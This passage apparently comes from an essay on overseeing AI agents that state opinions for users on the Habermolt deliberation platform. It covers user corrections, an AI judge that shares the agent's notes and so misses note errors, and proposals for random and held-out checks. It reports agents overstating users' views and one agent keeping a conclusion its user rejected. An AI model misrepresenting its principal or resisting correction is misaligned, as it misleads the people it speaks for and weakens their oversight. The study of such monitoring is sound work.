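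A lack of corrections is hard to interpret under either system. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran noted that if agencies feared Congress enough to obey it completely, Congress would never need to punish them, and an observer would see the same thing as if Congress had no control. Similarly, an owner who never corrects her delegate may have an excellent one, or she may never have checked its work.

### What Habermolt's users reviewed and corrected

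Habermolt's users can edit their agents' notes, opinions and rankings, ask for a rewrite, withdraw an opinion, or change a group statement that their agent has proposed. The platform then recalculates which statement has the most support. Discussions have no fixed end, so a correction can still count weeks later. The owner of a delegate that votes on legislation would seldom have this protection, because nobody can take back a vote after the count.

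The platform also sends each user a weekly email. An AI judge compares every action the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's stored notes and scores the risk that the action misrepresents her. The riskiest action appears at the top of the email, with a link to correct it. This is a kind of fire alarm, but the judge may miss actions based on mistaken notes because it relies on the same notes as the agent.

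If a user complained about the rules for building a garden shed, and her agent noted that she opposes planning rules in general, the agent might write opinions in her name against protecting farmland. The judge would compare these opinions with the notes and find them faithful. If one opinion happened to reflect her real view, the judge could flag it for contradicting the notes. The judge can catch an agent that departs from its notes, but she couldn't learn from the email that the notes themselves were wrong.

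Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform had ever revised one, and that 82 percent of opinions were never revised. The other 18 percent may include changes agents made on their own during scheduled reviews. Many users may have had no reason to care. Low and Duys observed that nobody bothers to check when a discussion won't change anything, and they found that bringing people back was at least as hard as representing them. Owners might look more carefully at votes on their taxes. But most of these users had the formal right to decide while their agents had effective control over decisions, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

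Low and colleagues also examined 15 complaints that users made to their agents. The complaints came from 12 exchanges, 9 of which ended with a revised opinion and 3 with the user giving up. About half of the complaints followed a special email about actions that looked risky, so they don't show what people do unprompted. Some users thought the agent had made their views too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to include a second position that it had left out, and one couldn't understand what the agent had written for him and asked for something simpler. A test that compared only yes and no answers would miss most of these errors.

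Correcting the agent did not always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point about history but kept the conclusion, and the user abandoned the revision. Even a successful correction usually changes only the notes and what the agent does next. If the agent has already expressed the same mistaken view in twenty discussions, the user has to find and fix each statement. The platform also can't distinguish between a user correcting a misunderstanding and one who has changed her mind. If she has changed her mind, the agent's earlier opinions were accurate when it wrote them.

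Low and colleagues suggest asking users which of these has happened and storing notes in separate pieces, so that the platform can trace each piece to the opinions it influenced. An owner could also keep some information out of the notes. If she answered 30 questions about real bills and withheld 10 of the answers from the delegate, a checker could compare its votes on those 10 bills with her answers and find errors in the notes themselves. A weekly email could include one action chosen at random as well as the one that looks riskiest. After a year of replies, she would have 52 random checks, enough to distinguish a delegate that is wrong 10 percent of the time from one that is wrong 40 percent of the time, but not from one that is wrong 15 percent.
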